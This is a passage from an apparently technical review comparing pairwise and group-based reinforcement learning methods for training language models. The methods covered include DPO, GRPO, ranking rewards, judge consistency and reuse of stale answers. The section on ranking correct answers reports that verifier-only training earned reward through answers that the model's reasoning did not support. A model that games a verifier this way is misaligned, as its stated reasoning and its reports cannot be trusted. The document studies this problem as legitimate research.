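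Refreshing the reference model kept the mathematics runs stable. Without it, the answers in online DPO became shorter and shorter, and the validation reward fell. At the start of training, the model's short answers were correct more often than its long ones, and the model seems to have learned to write shorter answers instead of reasoning better.

Refreshing the reference also makes online DPO almost identical to a policy gradient. If the reference is refreshed before each update, as the settings for the online runs imply, every pair keeps its starting weight of $\beta/2$. The average update for each prompt then has the same direction as GRPO's, so the two methods should give similar results on mathematics. Results from the online runs are weaker evidence about DPO with a fixed reference, where a pair's weight falls as the model learns to prefer the correct answer.

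### Does it help to use every pair?

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested whether DPO improves when it uses the answers it normally discards. Their GroupDPO loss is the average over all mixed pairs that Leng and colleagues later used under the same name. With $k$ correct answers among $G$, it is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{GroupDPO}}=\frac{1}{k(G-k)}\sum_{c}\sum_{r}\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(y_c,y_r)$$

where $c$ runs over the correct answers and $r$ over the incorrect ones. With three correct answers among eight, it combines 15 pairs.

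The extra pairs did not substantially change performance compared with one random pair. The team then added a GRPO term to the GroupDPO loss, with a weight of 0.01 or 0.001, and again found no substantial change in reward or in the variety of the model's output.

The result is strong evidence that extra comparisons teach less than the first, since 15 pairs should otherwise have been far better than one. It fits better with the statistical estimate, in which the 15 overlapping pairs reduce noise only as much as 3.75 independent pairs would. Training also takes many small steps, so much of the noise cancels out from one step to the next. Zhou and colleagues also saw no clear gain in accuracy when they used four times as many generations per update.

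A less noisy update helps most when the developer also raises the learning rate. The paper lists no separate learning rate for GroupDPO, so its experiments may not have tested this benefit of the extra pairs. The only evidence is validation curves, without test scores or repeated runs, so a one-point gain could easily go unnoticed.

The experiment suggests that once the model has written a whole group of answers, training on only two of them loses little. This doesn't mean that a developer can generate just two answers per prompt. The random pair came from a larger pool, which was more likely to contain both a correct and an incorrect answer.

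The pool size also matters for the main comparison, but the paper doesn't report it for DPO. On MATH-500, GRPO reached 55.7% with groups of four, 58.1% with groups of eight and 57.6% with groups of twelve. If each DPO pair came from eight answers, DPO and GRPO did about equally well with the same number of generations. If the pairs came from larger pools, DPO needed more generations to match GRPO.

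### Open-ended requests

For requests whose answers no program can check, the team trained on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. GRPO used a reward model's scores for all the answers, while DPO used only the best and the worst answer. Judge models compared the trained model's answers with a baseline model's on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The table gives AlpacaEval results judged by GPT-4 and corrected for length, and Arena-Hard results judged by GPT-4o.

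| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 54.3% |

Fresh answers made an even larger difference here than in mathematics. Online DPO scored 8 points higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval and 4 points lower on Arena-Hard, and it led in three of the four benchmark-judge combinations. GRPO therefore gained no consistent advantage from using the middle-scoring answers or the exact differences between scores.

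Part of the improvement may be due to longer answers. Answers grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model tended to favour long ones. The team tried to limit the effect by adjusting the reward for length when choosing which saved version of each model to test.

Skill did not carry over between open-ended requests and math. Online DPO on open-ended requests alone lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Mixing both kinds of prompts in each batch raised accuracy to 57.3% and kept the gains on open-ended requests. The team did not try this with GRPO.

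### What one set of runs can settle

The Meta study covers one model with 8 billion parameters, and its main runs limited sequences to 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. Reasoning models often write much longer answers, which can make a pair lose its DPO weight sooner when the reference is fixed.

DPO also needed some tuning. Runs often diverged suddenly until the team raised a stabilising constant in the optimiser, which turns gradients into parameter changes. For mathematics, they raised it from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$. Refreshing the writing copy every 100 updates gave the best MATH-500 score but made training too unstable with the settings for open-ended requests. A developer who tunes DPO less carefully might get worse results than these.

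Training with either pairs or groups also made the model more predictable. The entropy of the next token fell sharply in all mathematics runs with refreshed answers, and such a drop can leave a model with fewer different solutions to try. Adding a loss term that rewards entropy did not reliably prevent it.

### Experiments in which groups did better

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that training on groups of answers worked clearly better than training on pairs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on NuminaMath problems and averaged accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks. Most of their methods generated four answers to each of 1,024 prompts per round.

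| Method | What it learns from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | Pairs, rebuilt from time to time | 48.8% |
| RAFT | Correct answers only | 52.3% |
| PPO | All answers, with a learned baseline | 52.5% |
| Reinforce | All answers, without a baseline | 53.9% |
| RAFT++ | Correct answers only, with clipping | 56.1% |
| GRPO | All answers, relative to their group | 56.3% |

The 7.5-point gap between DPO and GRPO is large, but it has several causes. The DPO run used a different codebase, and its pairs were not always fresh. Minerva Math alone, on which DPO scored 31.2% and GRPO 45.5%, accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap.

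A shortage of sampled answers probably doesn't explain DPO's low score. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes a recipe, apparently from the same codebase, that samples 8 or 16 answers per prompt and pairs the one the verifier scored highest with a random failed one. If Xiong and colleagues used this recipe, DPO had at least twice as many answers per prompt as GRPO.

A shortage of comparisons is not a convincing explanation either. RAFT++ discards wrong answers and trains only on correct ones, yet it came within 0.2 points of GRPO. It learned faster at first, but its output soon became less varied and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues conclude that wrong answers help the model keep exploring. DPO also learns from wrong answers, so it should share this benefit.

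Xiong and colleagues attribute GRPO's lead over Reinforce mainly to prompts on which every answer is wrong. Reinforce gave wrong answers a reward of −1, so it pushed down all the answers to such a prompt, while GRPO ignored these prompts, as DPO does. This explanation is uncertain. Subtracting the group's mean reward also removes these prompts from the update, but adding only that step to Reinforce did not improve the reward.

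Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, also found an advantage for GRPO, but compared it with offline DPO. Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, with four fresh answers per prompt for GRPO and stored pairs for DPO. Over three runs each, GRPO reached 58.0% and DPO 49.1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Because the two methods differed in both the loss and the use of fresh answers, we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap. In the Meta study, fresh answers accounted for almost all of a similar gap.

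The advantage also disappeared on the harder MATH benchmark, where the same two models scored 26.6% and 26.5%. Li suggests that the choice of method matters mostly for tasks that demand a particular answer format. But at this model size, scores under strict and lenient format rules differed by less than 1.4 points, so formatting probably explains little of the 8.9-point gap on GSM8K. The GRPO model may just have become better at the kind of problem it was trained on. With a model of half a billion parameters, DPO led on GSM8K by 34.0% to 32.5%.

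Li then compared 20 versions of the pairwise loss, with five runs each. None was significantly better than plain DPO after correction for the number of tests, and one was significantly worse. This rules out only large improvements. The standard deviation for plain DPO was 2.3 points, and even a version that averaged 4.1 points more was not significantly better.

### Pairs of whole attempts or pairs of steps?

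An agent that searches the web and calls other tools makes many decisions before it answers. Truong and colleagues trained such an agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with four attempts per question. They compared DPO with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for agents that gives every step of an attempt the same final reward. Bamboogle and 2Wiki contain questions that need several searches, and GAIA tests general assistants.

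| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 60.0% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| DPO on the best and worst attempt | 61.6% | 61.5% | 21.3% | 30.0% |
| Flow-GRPO | 69.6% | 77.2% | 33.1% | 40.0% |
| DPO with added pairs of steps | 76.0% | 76.0% | 36.2% | 43.3% |
| The same, with more weight on hard pairs | 81.6% | 81.5% | 41.7% | 50.0% |

With one pair of whole attempts, DPO scored 8 to 16 points lower than Flow-GRPO. Truong and colleagues argue that such a pair doesn't show which step made one attempt better than the other. But Flow-GRPO has the same weakness, since it also scores each attempt only by its result.

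The method of choosing pairs may have hurt DPO more. At a pass rate of 10%, all four attempts fail about two thirds of the time, but their scores can still differ because of the small deductions for tool calls and length. When they do, DPO learns to prefer the failure with the smaller deductions, and at the first update this pair counts as much as one that contrasts a success with a failure.

The method pairs each step of the better attempt with a similar step of the worse one. It looks for the same action, the same tool and similar notes in the agent's memory, and keeps the matches in chronological order. It then applies the DPO loss to every pair. This raised scores by 13 to 15 points on all four benchmarks, with the same number of attempts per question.

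These extra comparisons contain no new verdicts, but they helped much more than the extra pairs in Lanchantin and colleagues' GroupDPO test. GroupDPO adds contrasts between whole answers, which overlap heavily. Matching steps instead changes how the update divides credit within an attempt, which could matter more when an attempt involves many separate decisions.

The comparison with Flow-GRPO is not fully controlled. Flow-GRPO's scores appear to come from the paper that introduced it, so the training budgets may differ. On AIME 2024, Flow-GRPO leads simple DPO by only three of the 30 problems. The comparison among the three versions of DPO is more reliable because Truong and colleagues trained them all in their own set-up.

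### Contrasting each correct answer with all the wrong ones

A group loss can also keep the feature that sets DPO apart from GRPO, which is that pairs the model already orders correctly count for less. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) introduces such a method, ConSPO. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, $s$, and needs no reference model. Training then maximises

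$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tau\log\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{e^{s_i/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Here $i$ runs over the $k$ correct answers, $j$ runs over the wrong ones, and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how strongly score differences affect the weights. Each fraction is the chance of picking one correct answer from a set that contains it and all the wrong ones. With one correct and one wrong answer, this becomes a DPO-style loss without the reference model. ConSPO also subtracts a small margin from the score of each correct answer, so that the model has to separate correct and wrong answers more clearly. The margin rises from 0 to 0.01 during the first 30% of training.

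All methods in the experiments used eight answers per prompt. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, or four for the 3B model. DisCO is an earlier method that also increases the contrast between correct and incorrect answers.

| Model | GRPO | DisCO | ConSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.4% | 28.6% | 29.2% |
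| Qwen3-4B-Base | 30.3% | 31.7% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 55.1% | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 49.1% | 49.6% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 60.2% | – | 63.0% |

ConSPO scored 1.8 to 4.4 points higher than GRPO with every model. The figures are for each method's best checkpoint, and the paper reports no repeated runs, but ConSPO is unlikely to have led in all six comparisons by chance alone.

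The advantage probably doesn't come from the adaptive weights, though. The experiments set the temperature $\tau$ to 10, so ConSPO weights all wrong answers in a group almost equally, as GRPO does. If one wrong answer scores 1 higher than another, its tokens are on average 2.7 times as probable. The ratio of the two weights is $e^{1/\tau}$, so its push downwards is only 11% stronger, when it should be much stronger.

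The relative weight of prompts changes much more. When all scores are equal, ConSPO's total upward push on the correct answers is $(G-k)/(G-k+1)$. For groups of eight, this is 0.88 if one answer is correct and 0.50 if seven are. GRPO weights these two groups equally, so ConSPO favours hard prompts by comparison, which could explain part of its advantage.

In one test with the 1.5B model, replacing the ConSPO objective with a simple difference between the average scores of correct and wrong answers lowered accuracy from 44.4% to 42.7%. The paper takes this as evidence that the adaptive weights help. But if the simpler version also went back to GRPO's balance between prompts, that could have caused the drop instead. The simpler version still beat ordinary GRPO by 2.7 points, so most of ConSPO's lead over GRPO with this model had other causes.

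In another test, accuracy fell to 44.1% without the margin and to 43.9% with the margin held constant throughout training. But a margin of 0.01 divided by a temperature of 10 changes the exponent by only 0.001, which can hardly affect training. Differences of half a point are therefore probably due to chance.

Implementation can matter far more than the choice between these losses. CISPO, a variant of GRPO that clips differently, collapsed to 5.2% on GSM8K in Li's runs with a 1.5B model. CISPO averaged 41.5% and beat GRPO in the ConSPO experiments, which also used a 1.5B model.

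### Memory and training time

Each update takes less computation with a pair than with a group. Computing an answer's probability takes one pass through the model, and computing its gradient takes roughly as much work as two more. DPO also needs the answer's probability under the reference model, which brings the total to about four passes per answer, or eight per pair. GRPO on a group of eight takes about 24 passes without a penalty for distance from the reference model and 32 with it. If both methods sample eight answers, generation takes the same amount of computation, but training on the pair takes a quarter to a third as much as training on the group.

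Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 processors for training and 8 for generation in most of their runs, so training on fewer answers can save a lot of computation in such a system. The paper gives no running times for the two methods, however.

They also point out that pairs need less memory. A program can avoid much of this difference by processing a group's answers one at a time and adding up their gradients, though a large group still takes longer than a pair. GRPO's weights depend only on the rewards, so they are available before this starts. GroupDPO's weights depend on the scores of all the answers, so the program must first compute those scores in a separate pass.

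PPO takes extra compute because it trains a value network to provide the baseline. *SRPO* (2026) compared PPO and GRPO using the same number of answers per prompt and averaged the results over five runs. PPO took 1.2 times as much training compute as GRPO and scored 65.8% on MATH-500, compared with 72.2% for GRPO. This is evidence for using the group mean as a baseline, but not for groups over pairs, because PPO is not a pairwise method.

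Generating fresh answers can add more computation than any of these differences. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li's GRPO runs took about six times as long as imitating worked solutions, and used two processors instead of one. Online DPO would also need most of this extra computation. Resampling to fill the batch with mixed groups adds more. In Lian's DAPO runs, it increased computing time per step by over 25%, and the best overall results came without it.

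Semi-online DPO also saves time, because with $s=100$ the writing copy can produce answers for the next 100 updates in parallel, without waiting for new parameters. In the Meta study's mathematics runs, this saved time with no visible loss of accuracy.

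## When does ranking answers beat marking them right or wrong?

In the Meta study's mathematics runs, training on pairs and training on groups both used the same verifier's marks, so neither could teach the model anything those marks left out. Right-or-wrong marking gives every correct answer the same score, whether the reasoning is sound or the result is a lucky guess. It gives every wrong answer a 0, whether the solution is right until a slip in the last line or never addresses the problem. A ranking can record these differences if the judge can detect them.

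*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an example of a correct answer with bad reasoning. The model derives X = −11 but then states the correct answer, 10. The verifier checks only the final answer, so the model would earn the full reward.

### What ranks add to a uniform group

If all eight answers in the running example were correct, or all eight were wrong, every GRPO advantage would be zero. If a judge ranks the answers instead, and the reward changes by the same amount from each place to the next, the best answer gets an advantage of +1.53 and the worst −1.53, with the other six spaced evenly between them. About two thirds of the groups in the run by Wang and colleagues were all correct or all wrong after eight answers, so ranking could let a model learn from much more of each batch.

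But these advantages are the same however small the differences between the answers. If all eight are equally good, the update arbitrarily pushes four up and four down. These pushes average to zero over many groups, but they add noise. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group whose rewards differ the same total squared weight, so an arbitrary ranking adds about as much noise as a real contrast between right and wrong. If two thirds of groups were uniform and received arbitrary rankings, the variance of the update would roughly triple.

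Systematic errors are worse because they don't average out. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, notes that a wrongly ordered pair within a group makes GRPO update the model in the wrong direction. In a uniform group, style may be the clearest difference left for the judge to reward. Comparisons seem especially vulnerable to this. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues added irrelevant features that a judge model favors, and about 35% of its pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% of its absolute scores.

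When every answer in a group fails, a ranking only shows which failure is the least bad. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) describes a system in which several judges rank the whole group and may declare ties. The system skips a group if every attempt triggers a hard failure.

### Ranks as a small bonus: RLRR

*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) combines a verifier with a ranking model in a method called Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR). The verifier first marks each answer right or wrong. The ranking model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, then ranks the answers in sets of four. Next, the program sorts the whole group, putting correct answers above wrong ones and shorter correct answers above longer ones, with length compared in steps of 2,048 tokens. The ranking model therefore affects only the order among wrong answers and among correct answers of similar length.

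In the hybrid version of RLRR, the answer in place $r$ out of $r_{\max}$ receives

$$s=s^{\text{rule}}+\tau\tanh\Big(\frac{r_{\max}}{r}-1\Big)$$

where $s^{\text{rule}}$ is the verifier's 0 or 1 and $\tau$ is 0.1. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the bonus is about 0.1 for first place, 0.076 for fourth place out of eight and zero for last place. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages. A final step stops the advantage of a correct answer from falling below −0.001 and that of a wrong answer from rising above +0.001.

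The table works this out for groups of eight, with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation.

| Place | Three correct, five wrong | All correct | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.29 | +1.12 | +0.001 |
| 2 | +1.29 | +1.10 | +0.001 |
| 3 | +1.28 | +0.93 | +0.001 |
| 4 | −0.69 | +0.47 | +0.001 |
| 5 | −0.74 | −0.001 | −0.13 |
| 6 | −0.78 | −0.001 | −0.71 |
| 7 | −0.81 | −0.001 | −1.20 |
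| 8 | −0.84 | −0.001 | −1.58 |

In the mixed group, the ranks barely change the advantages, which are +1.29 and −0.77 under plain GRPO. Almost all of hybrid RLRR's effect therefore comes from uniform groups, where dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns a bonus of at most 0.1 into full-sized advantages. The method reinforces the better half of an all-correct group and discourages the worse half of an all-wrong one.

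A "pure" version leaves the verifier's mark out of the reward and gives the ranked answers evenly spaced rewards between 1 and 0, though it still ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Niu and colleagues trained two DeepSeek-distilled models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, with eight answers per problem. They tested them on eight mathematics benchmarks and two kinds of logic puzzle.

| Method | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, logic | 8B, mathematics | 8B, logic |
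|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.3% | 7.4% | 61.6% | 32.4% |
| GRPO | 53.4% | 12.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| DAPO | 54.0% | 17.6% | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| RLRR, hybrid | 55.4% | 24.8% | 65.9% | 64.8% |
| RLRR, pure | 55.5% | 18.8% | 64.1% | 61.9% |

Hybrid RLRR beat GRPO by 2 to 3 points in mathematics and by more than 10 in logic. The 8B model's answers were also shorter, averaging 5,025 tokens compared with 6,567 under GRPO, as expected, since Hybrid RLRR ranks short answers higher. Sorting by length doesn't explain the gain in accuracy, because removing it in a separate test with the 1.5B model left accuracy practically unchanged.

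A more troubling test replaced the ranking model's order with a random one, while keeping correct answers above wrong ones. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 36.3% with GRPO, 37.5% with the random order and 38.0% with the ranking model. Over two thirds of the gain over GRPO therefore required no judgement of quality beyond correctness. Niu and colleagues attribute this to strictly separating correct from wrong answers, but GRPO's 0/1 rewards already do that. The gain from random order may be due to chance, since the table has no error bars, or it may resemble the gains that Mao and colleagues found with random rewards.

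The benefit also depended on group size. RLRR led GRPO by 0.4 points with four answers per prompt and by 1.0 with eight, but the two tied at 55.4% with sixteen, when fewer groups are uniform. RLRR with eight answers reached 55.3%, so in this experiment ranking helped about as much as doubling the number of answers. Ranking also added little computation. For 100 updates, training took 72.8 processor hours with the verifier alone, 79.1 with the ranking model, and 85.5 with a conventional reward model, which processes each answer separately.

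### Ranking only the correct answers

Jia and colleagues use ranking to improve the reasoning behind correct answers. They train a model that answers questions about images. After the verifier has marked the eight answers, a judge model reads all the correct ones together and sorts them into tiers, with ties allowed. If $n$ answers are correct, each gets the score

$$\frac{\text{number of correct answers ranked below it}+\tfrac12\times\text{number tied with it}}{n-1}$$

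The program subtracts the average of these scores from each one and adds the result to the verifier's mark. Wrong answers keep a reward of 0. The ranking therefore moves reward from weaker to stronger correct answers without changing the total.

In the running example, suppose the judge prefers $y_1$ and rates $y_2$ and $y_3$ equally. The scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, which average 0.5, so the rewards become 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. After GRPO's standardisation, $y_1$ has an advantage of +2.12, the other two correct answers have +0.71, and the wrong ones have −0.71. Unlike hybrid RLRR, this method makes a large difference in mixed groups too.

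It also restores the update when every answer in a group is correct, unless the judge rates them all equally good. A group with only wrong answers still contributes nothing. The method has no safeguard like RLRR's to protect correct answers, so when eight correct answers are ranked in strict order, the last one gets an advantage of −1.53, twice the penalty that plain GRPO gives a wrong answer in the running example.

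Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with each type of reward and tested it on 500 problems from each of five benchmarks. Their main measure, reliability-conditioned accuracy, is the share of answers that are correct and supported by their reasoning. To check for support, a judge model extracts the conclusion the reasoning implies and compares it with the stated answer.

| Reward | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
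|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Verifier only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| Verifier and step-by-step reward model | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| Verifier and separate judge scores | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| Verifier and groupwise ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

Training with the verifier alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but nearly all of the gain came from answers that the model's reasoning didn't support. The measure peaked at about 51% after 20 to 30 updates and then fell. Groupwise ranking beat the verifier alone by 7.3 points, of which 5.0 came from more consistent reasoning and 2.3 from higher accuracy.

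The 2.4-point lead over separate scores is less certain. With 2,500 test problems, each figure has a sampling error of about a point, and the two methods differed in more than whether the judge ranked or scored the answers. Only the ranking judge saw the reference answer. The scoring judge also rated wrong answers, so a wrong answer with plausible reasoning could score as high as a correct one with poor reasoning.

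Jia and colleagues also had the judge repeat its work four times on the same answers to 500 prompts. The average variance of the rewards was 0.026 when the judge scored each answer separately and 0.016 when it ranked them. Some of this difference arises because the ranking reward for a wrong answer is always zero. The formula for converting ranks into rewards made little difference, with the four formulas tested giving results between 53.2% and 54.7%.

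### Training directly on the winners

Methods that train on rankings without first turning them into rewards go back to around 2024. They include LiPO (Listwise Preference Optimization), PRO and RSO, which de Vries and colleagues describe as using the Plackett–Luce likelihood as the training objective. In their own paper, de Vries and colleagues take a similar listwise view and ask how a model should change to make the preferred order of a batch of its answers more likely. If the Plackett–Luce model describes the order and the batch contains two answers, the result is DPO.

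GRPO comes from a different model of the feedback, in which one answer wins the whole batch with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. The weight of answer $i$ in the update is then

$$r_i-\log\sum_{k}e^{r_k}\;\le\; r_i-\frac1N\sum_k r_k$$

where $N$ is the number of answers. The right-hand side is GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation. GRPO therefore replaces the exact baseline with a simpler one.

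The method that de Vries and colleagues propose, Follow the Winners, draws $C$ attempts at random from a store of recent ones, keeps the best $K$, and trains the model to imitate them. If $K=1$ and the store is large, an attempt is

$$C(1-u)^{C-1}$$

times as likely to be chosen as under random selection, where $u$ is the share of the store that is better. With $C=5$, this factor is 5 for the best attempt and 0.31 for the median one. With $C=2$, it is 2 and 1. The attempts need not belong to the same task, which helps when an agent works on a live system that nobody can reset. But an easy task then produces more winners than a hard one.

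In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Follow the Winners did about as well as GRPO and PPO when it kept one or two attempts out of five. When it kept three, the success rate peaked at about 40% and then collapsed. The rewards only distinguished success from failure. If fewer than three of the five attempts succeed, the method fills the remaining places with failures and imitates them. This happens 68% of the time at a success rate of 40% and 94% of the time at 20%, so a falling success rate leads the method to imitate more failures, which lowers the rate further. When the method keeps only one attempt ($K=1$), it needs just one success to avoid imitating a failure.

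On Search-R1, a set of questions that require web-style searches, a 3B model trained with Follow the Winners answered 35.5% correctly, compared with 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO. The comparison is approximate because the GRPO and PPO figures come from an earlier paper.

Two simpler experiments show when discarding the size of a reward helps and when it hurts. In one, the model chose between an option that paid 10 on average and one that paid 0 on average but varied enormously. As the variation grew, DPO and Follow the Winners drifted towards choosing at random, because the worse option paid more than 10 almost half the time. GRPO kept choosing the better option if the learning rate was low enough. In the other, occasional extreme payoffs disrupted GRPO's average, but the methods that use only the order of rewards remained stable.

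### How many judgements does a ranking take?

For essays, research reports and other tasks without a verifier, a developer needs a judge model to score, compare or rank the answers. The number of calls to the judge depends on the method and the group size.

| Method | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Compare every pair | 28 | 120 | 2,016 |
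| One knockout tournament | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| Rank the whole group at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the group size roughly quadruples the number of judge calls needed to compare every pair. *ArenaRL* (2026) describes this as too many calls for training with large groups, and uses full pairwise comparison only as a standard for judging tournaments that need fewer calls. Ranking the whole group at once takes only one call, but the judge must read all the answers together, which becomes difficult when they are long.

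A knockout tournament gives a rough ranking. With eight answers in random order, the second-best has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and finishing with no wins. Repeating the tournament with new pairings reduces the effect of luck.

*RankBuffer* (2026) saves judge calls by reusing earlier judgements. For each prompt, it keeps a short list of ranked answers, starting with four, and the judge places each new answer on that list. A second call ranks any new answers that land in the same gap. In the paper's main run, this took about nine calls per group of eight answers, compared with 28 for comparing every pair.

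### How consistent are the judges?

Judge models seem to rank more accurately than they score. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two judge models assessed descriptions of a simulated spacecraft landing. Both were more accurate when comparing or ranking descriptions than when scoring them separately. The stronger judge ranked better than the weaker one but scored worse, because it gave so many descriptions a 0 or a 9 that half of all pairs tied. Its rankings produced ties in only 2.7% of pairs.

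Comparisons also have a weakness, because a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no ranking can agree with all three judgements. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) compared judge models with teachers who had chosen the easier of two texts for students. The judges favoured a text because of its position mostly when the two texts were close in difficulty. Judges that more often changed their verdict when the texts swapped places also produced more contradictory sets of three judgements, with a correlation of 0.93. This matters for training because a model's answers to one prompt are often similar, and a full ranking has to separate even the closest of them.

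Having the judge compare each pair in both orders can help, but it doubles the number of calls. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that this reduced contradictions by 17% to 44% for stronger judges, but could increase them for weaker ones. Allowing ties made contradictions more likely. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), letting the judge reason before each comparison made it more accurate but more contradictory.

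### Results without a verifier

The cleanest comparison is between a reward model's scores and the order of those same scores. Niu and colleagues tested this with a 1.7B model on WritingBench. Using ranks instead of scores raised the result from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. Their own ranking model reached 81.3, but it also had different training data, so we can't attribute the larger gain to the ranking format alone. *RRC* (2026), which derives rewards from a judge model's rankings, reports an increase from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 over existing ways of constructing rewards.

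Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found larger gains in *Tournament-GRPO*, where they trained a 7B model to search the web and write long reports, eight per prompt. The table shows the results after the first pass through the training data. The row for separate scores is an average over five methods.

| Judging method | Calls per prompt | Training hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 |
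| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 |

Comparing reports mostly worked better than scoring them separately, but it took at least five times as long. The number of calls doesn't explain the extra time, since one tournament needed fewer calls than separate scoring and each extra tournament added only three to five hours. The scores are noisy, since adding a fourth tournament lowered the score by 6 points when it should have made the ranking more accurate. The best of the five scoring methods reached 42.8, slightly more than a single tournament. After the second pass, another scoring method reached 50.7, about the same as comparing all pairs, while the best tournament setting reached 55.1.

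In *RankBuffer*, an 8B model averaged 57.3 across four benchmarks with ranking, compared with 53.4 for the best method that scored each answer separately. The best competing ranking method performed about as well but used more than twice as many judge tokens.

The quality of the judgements mattered. When the judge was given only the stored answers' labels, not their text, *RankBuffer*'s result on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 82.8 to 51.9, far below the 72.7 achieved with separate scores. But *RankBuffer* and Yang and colleagues each used the same judge model for training and testing, so part of the improvement may only reflect the judge's preferences.

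The robot experiment by Katkuri and colleagues, in which rankings had no consistent advantage over pairs, also depended heavily on the judge. When they replaced the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, with the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct in preliminary runs on a simple reaching task, the robot never succeeded.

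## What can be gained from answers generated earlier or by another model?

Most of the methods described so far use an answer for one update and then discard it. Using every answer twice would halve the generations needed per update, which is attractive because generation can take much more computing than training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, puts the ratio during reinforcement learning at about five to one for the 32-billion-parameter model and about 14 to one for the 7-billion one.

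How much a model can learn from an old answer depends on how far the model has changed since the answer was written. Engineers call an answer stale if the model has been updated since then. An answer can be stale even on its first use if the training program splits a large batch across many updates.

### Importance weighting and clipping

The policy gradient is an average over the answers that the current model would write. A stored batch contains too many of the answers that the older model preferred and too few of those that the current model prefers. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each answer's contribution by

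$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_t\rho_t$$

where $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for token $t$. An answer that is twice as likely now counts double. With these weights, old answers give the same average update as fresh ones, provided the old model could have written everything the current one can.

The weights add a lot of noise, however. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the answer's weight is about 21,000. If the token ratios vary independently by about 3%, for example, a batch of old answers is as useful as a fresh batch 41% of its size. If they vary by 10%, it takes 22,000 old answers to match one fresh one. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise warns that weighting whole answers makes the gradient much more variable as the answers get older.

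GRPO weights each token by its own ratio instead of multiplying the ratios together. A token stops contributing once training has pushed its ratio out of the clipping range, usually 0.8 to 1.2. Weighting tokens separately reduces the noise but introduces a bias, because a single token's ratio doesn't reflect how likely the current model would be to write the text before it.

Hou (2026) tested how much clipping matters in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*. Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with 256 answers per round, divided each round among 32 successive updates, and ran each method twice. Two methods that clip the ratios scored between 52.1% and 53.8%, about the same as the 52.6% of a run on fresh answers. Ignoring the answers' age gave 48.1% and 49.1%, and weighting without clipping gave 48.0% and 46.3%. Clipping therefore prevented the loss, but making 32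 small updates per round worked no better than making one large update.

### Why groups lose value with age

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, trained on much older answers. Ordinary GRPO generated new answers every 4 updates, while the stale runs generated them every 1,024. All runs made 4,096 updates, generated the same number of answers and used each answer once. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The last method, μ-GRPO, is their own.

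| Model | GRPO, every 4 | GRPO, every 1,024 | μ-GRPO, every 1,024 | Hours, GRPO every 4 and μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
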